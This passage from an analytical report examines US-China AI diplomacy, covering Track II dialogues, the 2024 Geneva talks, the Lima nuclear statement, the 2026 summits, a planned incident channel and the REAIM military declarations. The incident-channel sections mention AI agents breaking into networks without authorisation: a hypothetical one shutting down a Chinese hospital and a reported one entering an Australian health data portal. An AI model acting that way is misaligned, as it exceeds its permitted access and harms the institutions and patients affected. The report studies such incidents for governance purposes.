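It is harder to tell whether the Chinese participants need official approval. Most work for state universities or think tanks, so they probably could not attend for years against their government's wishes, but the published accounts do not describe a formal requirement for permission. Li notes that Western researchers often cannot tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion or the state's position. For diplomats, a participant's closeness to the government is partly an advantage,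 because it makes them a better guide to what the government might accept.

Funders have their own reasons for supporting the talks, and foundations that want cooperation are unlikely to pay for talks among people who oppose it. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, and Li also names Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, as a funder of research cooperation. Minderoo's founder, the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, promoted a principle of "no harm to citizens" in war in his opening remarks at the 2025 event. Brookings stressed its independence there, and there is no evidence that Forrest dictated any conclusions.

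Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in Track II talks or AI safety, to rate 12 possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks, which were nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about almost every topic. The sample is too small to represent either profession, and Kimmel found the respondents largely through his own contacts. Still, the difference is what one would expect if optimists are more likely to be invited to Track II talks or to keep attending them.

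The circle of organisers is also small. Fynn Heide, for example, co-founded the Safe AI Forum and helped write *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who run such talks. Li sees these personal ties as a strength because they can survive when one channel closes. The ties also make it easy to mistake agreement within one network for agreement between two countries. Li argues that in Washington, the experts who join these talks seldom mix with those who advise Congress on competition with China.

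### What people can discuss without revealing secrets

According to *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a meeting about the dangers of AI can make them worse by spreading knowledge about how to build more dangerous systems or by revealing how capable a country's systems already are.

Like the institutes' testing techniques, other safety methods can help a rival improve its own systems. For example, developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to behave better, and this training also makes the model more useful. Participants can also reveal capabilities, either by accident when they discuss where their companies are investing or deliberately in the hope of building trust. A rival could then learn which systems are vulnerable, or decide that it can safely behave more aggressively.

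Guest and Williams identify many topics that carry less risk. The right-hand column below follows from their reasoning about what to avoid.

| Subject | Safer to discuss | Riskier to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | How to organise outside audits before a release | Unpublished details of the model under audit |
| Technical safety | Ways to detect unusual behaviour or stop a model seeking power | Methods that also make models more capable |
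| Testing | Rules for evaluations, and tests of whether a model could evade oversight | Unpublished results that reveal a country's capabilities |
| International rules | Red lines, and which institutions could uphold them | Secret weaknesses that a rule is meant to cover |

The topics in the safer column include much of what a coalition would need to settle before it could write rules. In the Thailand series, participants acted out a crisis in which one country's weapon killed another country's pilot because of an algorithm's mistake. They concluded that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the first country had documented its safety work in advance. They then worked on standards for testing weapons and investigating incidents, neither of which required them to share a design.

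Guest and Williams do not consider whether attending a meeting exposes participants to spies. One of the former officials in the Thailand series assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, but did not mind much because the Americans wanted their views to reach Beijing.

This advice conflicts with the demand for more engineers. The people who know most about frontier models could also reveal the most confidential information, and Guest and Williams note that developers might not want their employees to attend. A convenor can invite engineers who have left a company, or limit current employees to discussing published research, but the discussion will then be less informed about the newest systems.

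### Companies and campaigners

A company can join an agreement even if its government stays away, as Zhipu did in Seoul. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the drafters of the Seoul commitments had approached other Chinese companies too, but no other Chinese developer signed at the summit.

The Seoul commitments and the later Chinese version both include promises to test models for severe threats and be open about the models' limitations. The Seoul signatories also agreed to decide in advance which risks would be unacceptable and what they would do if a model reached that level of risk. The Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models. An alliance guided by China's industry ministry led the Chinese initiative, and some of the alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for regulation. It would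 therefore be misleading to treat the Chinese companies as a separate party that reached agreement without the state.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes companies' compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy and says no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. DeepSeek signed the first Chinese pledge but did not sign a second one.

Industry groups could do more to connect the US and China. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recommend that international consortia include Chinese companies in existing discussions or set up separate ones with them. They suggest starting with ways to show where content came from. That topic would probably be easier to discuss than dangerous capabilities, although American export restrictions could still make companies cautious.

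Company leaders also gained more access to heads of government in 2026. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta, Mistral and several start-ups to the G7. Two weeks later, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Salesforce's chief executive Marc Benioff and the head of the UN's telecommunications agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Tanner and colleagues report that it has about 44 members, including the leaders of Estonia, Kazakhstan, Singapore and Togo.

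The commission includes countries from both the American and the Chinese groupings, but the seven executives that Tanner and colleagues name all work for American or Canadian companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The commission's first priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which gives companies that want to sell AI in new markets an obvious reason to take part. Taking part may also win them friends among governments without committing anyone to safety rules.

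Campaigners and academics rarely get this kind of access, but they can submit their views when an organiser asks for them. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its dialogue in Geneva. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A coalition that consulted only governments might therefore give safety less weight. However, contributors to a consultation do not get a vote. Edelman points out that "intergovernmental" in UN language generally means companies and civil society are not invited.

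Employees of AI companies can also act separately from their employers, as they did with the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. A letter can draw attention to a problem, but it doesn't give the signatories a place in a negotiation. Their employers can still speak to governments privately and may give different advice.

### What the Cold War precedent supports

Edelman compares today's talks to those between the United States and the Soviet Union. The comparison is useful because historians have had decades to check what Cold War participants claimed. In 1957, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists from both blocs to meet in Pugwash, a Canadian village that gave its name to a long series of conferences.

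In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler traces how an idea from such a community became policy. American strategists and scientists argued that defences against nuclear missiles could make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe, because each would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. They first won support inside their own government and then explained the idea to Soviet colleagues, at Pugwash and elsewhere. Premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected limits on missile defence when he met President Lyndon Johnson in 1967. In 1972, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences.

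Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) looks more closely at the Soviet side, using evidence that includes Soviet documents and memoirs. He finds that scientists and other activists influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. Their success depended on how the Soviet state worked. Few people could reach the top leaders, but an idea that a leader accepted could quickly become policy. As the political system opened up in the late 1980s, activists gained more access, but so did their opponents.

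A case from 1986 shows both the promise and the limits of unofficial talks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Private citizens helped show that foreign scientists could monitor testing inside the Soviet Union, an issue governments had argued about for years. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in 1985, but the Reagan administration would not join him, and Soviet testing resumed in 1987.

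Given this history, unofficial talks could plausibly influence China on AI. Power there is also concentrated at the top, so a few scientists with access to leaders might matter more than another dozen meetings. But influence was slow, and the best-known cases are the ones where policy eventually changed. Many Cold War meetings had no visible effect.

Evangelista could also compare what activists said with what Soviet officials wrote and remembered. Nobody has yet made this comparison for the AI talks, so nobody can say how much of their claimed influence is real. The AI talks also start from a weaker position in one respect, because private companies build most frontier AI and their engineers are largely missing from the longest-running dialogue between the two countries. Several of the scientists in the Cold War talks had worked on nuclear weapons themselves or advised the governments that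 owned them.

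## What changes when the United States and China negotiate alone?

The organisers of the longest-running unofficial talks hoped that the two strongest AI powers would agree on something first and that others could join later. The United States and China have since tried negotiating alone, the smallest possible coalition. Together they hold about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, so in theory they could settle a great deal without anyone else. So far they have agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons and a plan for an emergency channel. An American official also reports an agreement on military decisions, but neither government has put it in writing.

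### Geneva, May 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, concludes that the two sides expected different conversations.

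Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies who led each delegation. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, although the ministry's arms control officials also deal with some AI issues. A department that manages relations with the United States will naturally raise whatever is straining them, which in 2024 included chips. The Americans had prepared to talk about dangerous models and probably had little authority to offer anything on export controls.

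The two accounts differ on technical expertise, which Asia Society considers was "sorely lacking" in Geneva. Both could be right if a few specialists accompanied a team of policy officials. The effect of the delegates is also hard to separate from that of their instructions, since Beijing may have sent diplomats because it already wanted to discuss export controls. In either case, each government had largely decided which topics it would raise by the time it chose its team.

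The channel did not survive the change of president in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalists ran the talks and no institution with technical knowledge and authority had a stake in them. A simpler explanation is that the new administration had other priorities. Camp and Bachman (2025) report in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* that three months after Trump took office, the administration had not said whether it would continue the dialogue. Talks between two governments stop as soon as one loses interest, but the institutes' network carried on when American support weakened, and Britain took over as coordinator.

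### The nuclear statement

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman, who work at Sandia, a US national laboratory, call this the most significant result of talks that otherwise achieved little.

The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but AI could also influence that decision earlier, for example by identifying a missile launch on radar or recommending a target. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines within those systems. His proposals appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 newsletter, along with the idea of extending the principle to Britain, France and Russia.

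The statement also did little to change American behaviour, because the United States already had a similar rule. Neither country can easily inspect the other's command system, so each has to take the other's word. The main gain was probably that China's president publicly accepted the principle.

### Three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and a fourth meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AI came up each time, but the two governments described the results differently.

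| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | No formal statement on the dialogue; Bessent speaks of talks on "AI protocols" |
| Washington, September | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for AI incidents | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November", and a channel for SI incidents |
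| Shenzhen, November | More cooperation on AI, which should remain under human control | No written account in the first days; Bessent reports an agreement on military decisions |

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 19 May that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had announced the dialogue after the Beijing summit. The spokesperson gave no agenda, but Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, a phrase that could cover almost any agenda.

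Bessent's aim would probably require more of China than of the United States, because the groups he had in mind can already download Chinese developers' open-weight models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views also appear in the May newsletter, warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. The two governments could therefore agree that misuse is dangerous but disagree about whether to restrict open models, the most obvious way to prevent it.

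In September, each government published its own text. The American text is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. The passages match almost word for word, except for the name of the technology and the date of the next exchange. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese passage, however, uses only "AI".

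American officials treat the two terms as synonyms, so the difference matters little for now. It could become a problem if the governments try to define which incidents they must report. The texts do not specify this, and Berkowitz points out that they also do not explain what each government would tell the other.

### Has the dialogue started, and does the channel work?

The November exchange may have happened, but there is no public report of a separate session. VOA had expected one around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November with Bessent present, so the two governments may count that conversation as the exchange they had promised. Officials could also have met without announcing it.

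A week before Shenzhen, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the governments were still establishing the incident channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government has since announced that the channel works. Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release, which is closer to what the Americans had wanted to discuss in Geneva.

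A telephone line between the two governments would be easier to set up than the reporting system behind it. If an AI agent built by an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network and shut it down, the company would first have to notice and tell its own government. An official would then have to judge whether the incident was serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing who understands the technology would have to receive the warning. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold and would probably need dedicated technical staff.

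The experts VOA interviewed suggest different thresholds for exchanging warnings. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Under Triolo's threshold, the governments would have to exchange many more warnings, including some about break-ins that caused no damage. Each would learn about dangerous behaviour earlier, but would also have to admit more failures of its own.

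China would also have to believe the warning. In the hospital example, Beijing might suspect that the American government had ordered the attack and was using AI as an excuse. Asia Society describes cyber operations as especially sensitive because of reported Chinese operations against American infrastructure and theft of intellectual property. Recent AI incidents have mostly involved cyber operations, so the channel would have to work in the field where the two countries trust each other least. A warning might also reveal a weakness that the recipient could exploit, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the governments protect such information.

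### What did they agree about military decisions?

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he added a second condition, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

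These conditions differ in scope. The first covers any military decision, which, read literally, would include a ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles. The second covers only major actions, and Bessent did not define "major". He also spoke of humans being "involved", which could mean anything from planning an attack to pressing a button to approve one that a computer recommends.

China's account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That sentence does not mention weapons, so while Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, the published Chinese wording does not confirm it.

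The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement covers far more than the Lima statement, which concerns only nuclear weapons. But both presidents issued the Lima statement, so it is better evidence of what China accepts.

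A human could also be present without really deciding anything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A useful rule would therefore have to specify which decisions people must make and perhaps how much time and information they need. Liao thinks experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, although the Brookings-Tsinghua teams have played through some.

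### Chips for safety

China wants better access to American technology, and the United States wants China to control dangerous AI. Negotiators could link the two issues in a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures.

China's interest in fewer export controls is well documented. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concludes that Beijing used the May summit partly to prevent new ones. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says it is very important for China to stop the "spiral" of American restrictions. It is less clear whether Beijing would make safety commitments in exchange for relief. Singer writes that the United States should reject such a deal "just as it was rejected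 in 2024", which suggests somebody raised the idea, but China has not publicly offered specific terms.

Singer also opposes a grand bargain to end the competition over AI, which he considers neither realistic nor desirable. He bases his alternative on the claim that China has become more worried about extreme risks for its own reasons. He cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for such risks, whose results Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found similar to his company's. If both governments now consider the danger real, the United States should not have to offer China concessions to discuss it.

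The deal also faces practical objections. Once Chinese companies have the chips, the United States cannot easily take them back, but China could abandon its safety measures at any time. Without a reliable way to check, the United States might not notice. The chips would also help Chinese developers build more capable models, which could increase the danger the deal was supposed to reduce.

The reply is that China needs a reason to join. It is behind in AI, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations has argued that it is close enough to believe it can catch up. A promise to slow down would make that harder, while American export controls would still hold China back. Beijing could see such a deal as a way to preserve the American lead. Cai does not ask for chips, but she insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United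 States defines alone.

The strength of this reply depends on what China would have to do. The two countries would give up little by exchanging test methods or warnings about accidents, and both would benefit, so Singer is probably right that no inducement is necessary. An agreement to limit training or delay a release would be a much greater sacrifice for the country that is behind. Shared fear might not be enough to secure it, and China would have good reason to demand something in return, such as chips or equal limits on American companies.

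Chips may also be losing some of their value as a reward. Bessent says that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence, but that Chinese companies have ordered few because they are trying to build their own. If so, the United States would have to offer more advanced chips, which are the ones it is least willing to sell. But Bessent was defending American policy when he said this, and he also claimed that Chinese chipmakers were many years behind.

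The two governments have already tied AI to trade without a formal bargain. According to Asia Society, Bessent leads the American side because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. His counterpart, He Lifeng, oversees China's trade talks with the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their teams discussed AI during economic consultations a few days before the September summit.

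This arrangement regularly puts AI safety before two powerful officials, but it exposes the talks to trade disputes. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and China has threatened to retaliate for the American export rule of 16 November. Xi still promised more cooperation on AI three days after that rule. The promise may have survived because both governments value it, or because it was too vague to be worth withdrawing.

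### What two governments can settle, and whom they need

Two leaders can agree quickly because they don't have to win over dozens of other governments. Trump and Xi approved a dialogue in May and an incident channel in September, but carrying out these decisions has been much slower. In May, Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, and six months later the channel was still not working. Asia Society expects the whole process to take at least one to two years.

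It attributes much of the difficulty to an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack the power to give orders, and the officials who have that power cannot test the models themselves. The table shows how Asia Society divides the main roles.

| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading or conducting talks | Treasury | Foreign and commerce ministries; He Lifeng for trade |
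| Testing models | CAISI; Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutions |
| Controlling releases | No agency with clear authority | Cyberspace Administration clears generative AI services |
| Handling security risks | National Security Agency and other security bodies | Security ministries |
| Military use | Defense Department | People's Liberation Army |

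The United States has the more serious problem with incident reports. CAISI's testing agreements with developers are voluntary, and it cannot stop a release. In April 2026, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its test results.

China has a regulator with more power over releases, but no official body that specialises in frontier risks. Its foreign ministry can discuss principles but cannot direct the security services, the industry ministry or the military. CnAISDA, the association of Chinese AI safety institutions, does not test models itself.

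The companies know most about their own models, but neither summit channel gives them a formal role. Singer wants the US government to work with frontier developers to prepare for the talks, partly so that officials don't accidentally reveal trade secrets. He would let the two countries discuss how to organise red-teaming, but not specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger or ways to make a model disclose sensitive data. He acknowledges that companies have their own interests, and they may advise against any rule that would delay a product.

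Bessent and He do not command armed forces, so the reported promise on military decisions depends on other officials. In September, the two governments agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They have not said whether the officials doing that work will also discuss AI.

These gaps help explain why experts on both sides recommend a narrow agenda. Xiao Qian, who helps run Tsinghua's unofficial talks with Brookings, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggests joint or parallel exercises, technical exchanges on testing, and communication about incidents. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

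### Russia and everyone else

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a three-way summit on the same day as their own meeting. The summit would have been a natural place to extend the Lima principle to Russia, as Sun had proposed in May. The leaders' joint text, which appears in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons, but does not mention AI.

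In the nuclear point, the leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. That dialogue could cover AI, but they set no date for it. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He mentioned no similar agreement with Putin.

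Trump also made it harder to turn a two-state deal into a global one. In a speech at the APEC summit that week, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he also promised not to allow such regulation, but called for caution about the technology's "bad elements". An incident channel is compatible with this position because it does not regulate anyone, but a treaty limiting what companies could build would be much harder to reconcile, even if China were the only other party.

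Other countries therefore cannot assume that a US-China agreement will lead to one that includes them. Singer sees the bilateral talks as a foundation for global action, since measures such as better security at biological laboratories have to work everywhere. Cai warns that AI governance must not become a "closed club" of a few technological powers and wants the Global South included. Her view suits Beijing, which presents WAICO as the open alternative to American groupings, but countries outside the talks have good reasons of their own to worry.

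In 2026, for example, Australia's government said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. The planned channel would let Washington warn Beijing about an incident like this if it affected China, but the September texts don't provide for warning Canberra. As a close US ally, Australia may hear through other routes. A country with weaker ties to Washington could be just as exposed and have no other way to find out.

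## How does the choice of members change what is agreed?

Two governments negotiating alone need only each other's consent, but a host that wants dozens of governments to sign has to find wording they can all accept or go without some of their signatures. The wording should therefore depend partly on which governments take part. One way to check this is to compare the texts with their lists of signatories. Military AI is a good place to start because governments have produced several comparable texts on it since 2023. The United States backed all of them until 2026, while China signed only one.

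### Two texts in The Hague

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first REAIM summit, which met in The Hague in February 2023 and produced a Call to Action. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, 57 governments agreed to the Call, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* put the number of endorsing governments at more than 60.

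China could sign the Call (REAIM, 2023) without changing much, because in most of its 25 paragraphs the signatories recognise, stress or welcome something. They come closest to accepting a duty when they promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions. They warn against adopting AI "without sufficient research, testing and assurance", but in the same paragraph they say that adopting it too slowly could put a military at a disadvantage.

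At the same summit, the United States released its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its twelve sets of best practices included one found in no other text in The Hague, that states should keep humans in control of the actions that inform and carry out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that promise together in 2022. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that no other country publicly signed on to this first draft.

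In November 2023, the United States released a revised version that had ten measures and dropped the nuclear clause. This time other states joined quickly. Thirty-two had endorsed it by 1 November, and Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* reported 45 by mid-month, without China. Fifty-four had endorsed it by the following March, when the endorsing states held their first plenary meeting and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

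The endorsing states promised to implement the ten measures. They should test military AI systems "within their well-defined uses and across their entire life-cycles", have senior officials oversee the riskiest applications, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the measures. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) write that the measures apply to everything from weapons to payroll software, and that only a state's own defence personnel need to be able to audit its systems. Other governments therefore must rely on what a state chooses to release.

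The United States gave up little. CNAS describes the first draft as essentially a restatement of existing American policy, and Steene and Jenks trace several of the final measures to Pentagon rules. Some of the other signatories, which included Libya and the Dominican Republic, may have had to change more.

Washington gained 54 signatories after dropping the nuclear clause from its declaration, but dropping it may not have been the reason. Its diplomats also had nine more months to recruit countries, and the clause, a promise about who controls nuclear weapons, places no limits on countries that have none. When the clause returned the next year in Seoul, more countries accepted it than had ever joined the American declaration.

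### Seoul and A Coruña

The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, adopted a Blueprint for Action. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports that 61 of the 96 countries present endorsed it. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* confirms that the United States was among them.

RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, highlights three parts of the Blueprint: human control over the use of nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data governance. The Blueprint (REAIM 2024) also calls for measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". It is weaker on testing than the American declaration, since its Seoul signatories committed only to further discussion of "rigorous testing and evaluation" and similar safeguards. They also stressed that work on responsible AI should not hamper research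 and development.

Delegations from 85 countries attended the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reports that 35 of them signed the declaration and that neither the United States nor China did. The share that signed fell from 64% in Seoul to 41%. Ten more countries had joined by July, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and only three of the 45 have nuclear weapons: Britain, France and Pakistan.

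The table compares the texts, including both versions of the American one.

| Text | States behind it | United States | China | Nuclear weapons | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US declaration, first version, February 2023 | No public endorsers besides its author | Yes | No | Human control | Rigorous testing |
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Warning against too little testing |
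| US declaration, final version, November 2023 | 45 that month, 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No | Nothing | Rigorous testing over a system's whole life |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | Human control | Further discussion of testing |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 by July 2026 | No | No | Nothing | Robust testing, with certification where appropriate |

The A Coruña text, REAIM (2026), is the most practical of the three summit texts. It invites states to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails, set up incident reporting, and consider appointing an official responsible for the whole subject. It lists loss of control among the risks. It is also the first of the three to mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and it warns that advances towards either could outpace the methods for checking that systems are safe.

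Other parts became weaker. The A Coruña text again left out the nuclear clause, and it also dropped Seoul's paragraph on keeping AI from spreading weapons of mass destruction. The Seoul signatories had referred to human control over the use of force, but the A Coruña signatories wrote that AI tools for decision support should "support, not replace" human judgement. They also agreed to consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, but these would not connect any of them to China or Russia and would add little to the links most of them already have with one another.

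The trade-off between depth and breadth implies that a smaller group will agree on more. The testing and documentation duties fit that prediction, but the nuclear clause does not. Britain and France had accepted the clause in 2022, yet the A Coruña text omits it. The omission cannot have been a concession in return for an American or Chinese signature, because neither country signed. Spain may still have left the clause out in the hope of attracting one of them, since a host circulates drafts long before it knows who will sign.

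The text also does little to explain why the United States refused to sign, since the declaration it wrote in 2023 already included legal reviews, training, audits and testing throughout a system's life. The administration in Washington and its relations with Europe had changed since then. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans gave another reason, a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible use but fear falling behind their rivals.

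### Why did China refuse in Seoul and accept in Lima?

In September 2024, China declined the Seoul Blueprint, which included a nuclear clause. Two months later, Xi and Biden issued their nuclear statement in Lima. The two cases are the best natural comparison in the record because they involved the same subject, the same Chinese leadership and the same American administration. They differed in wording, sponsor, forum and the number of governments involved, with only two taking part in Lima.

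The Seoul clause covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear weapons, which would probably include early warning of an attack, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. A government that wanted to use AI in early warning without having to explain how humans supervised it could accept the Lima statement and refuse the Seoul clause without contradicting itself.

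To sign in Seoul, China would have had to accept all 20 paragraphs of the text. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) attributes the refusal to the nuclear clause, which was only half of one paragraph. China may instead have objected to the passage on the use of force, or to another paragraph that acknowledges the American declaration. But there is some evidence that the nuclear commitment was itself a problem. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports that the White House had already disclosed a Chinese refusal to promise that humans would make decisions about nuclear weapons. Experts told the same outlet that Beijing had signalled support at the UN for human control over powerful weapons but avoided direct statements about it.

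However, the nuclear wording cannot explain China's whole record. China also stayed out of the final American declaration and the A Coruña text, neither of which has a nuclear clause.

American involvement alone does not explain China's objection in Seoul. Chinese officials then agreed on the subject with the United States itself, and in A Coruña they refused a text that Spain had sponsored and Washington would not sign. The sponsor may still have mattered in Seoul. The central phrase of the Seoul clause is identical to the one in the American draft of February 2023, which came from the joint promise with Britain and France. South Korean officials acknowledged that the Blueprint covered much of the same ground as the American declaration, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military*. Chinese officials may have felt that they were being asked to endorse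 somebody else's policy.

The choice of forum explains even less of China's behavior. At The Hague, China recommended working through the UN, and analysts told Wang that it was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. A preference for the UN would account for China's refusal in Seoul, but the Lima meeting was not a UN meeting either, and China had signed the Call to Action at an earlier summit in the same series as Seoul.

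In a bilateral deal, unlike in Seoul, China's main rival made the same promise at the same moment, and the two presidents appeared as equals. The United States was going to sign in Seoul anyway, so China could not have obtained anything from Washington in return for signing there. The Americans gave up little by making the bilateral promise, but Beijing may still have valued receiving it in public from the president. China could also have been saving the concession for the last meeting between Xi and Biden.

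China accepted the vague Call to Action and the single sentence from Lima, but refused the three texts that contained a longer list of practices. This may suggest that it avoids detailed commitments about its armed forces, whoever proposes them, though with only five cases the pattern could easily be a coincidence. The Lima statement was both narrower and bilateral, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether its scope or its bilateral form mattered more. A fair test would be to propose the Lima sentence in a text open to all states, or the Seoul clause in a US-China statement.

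### The general summits after Bletchley

At the summits on civilian AI, by contrast, China has signed the main declaration every time its government took part, while the United States and Britain have not always done so. The signatories at Bletchley in 2023 warned of catastrophic harm and held developers of the most powerful systems particularly responsible for making them safe, including through testing. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 (separate from the military summit there that September), a group of ministers that did not include China's went a little further by discussing setting thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be severe unless its developer took precautions.

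France took over the summit series in February 2025 and changed its purpose. President Macron wanted to talk about opportunity and investment. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries took part in Paris, whereas Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to about 100 people from some 30 countries. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs supporting the final statement. The published list names 57 countries, including China and India, but it prints Estonia twice and mixes governments with research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face.

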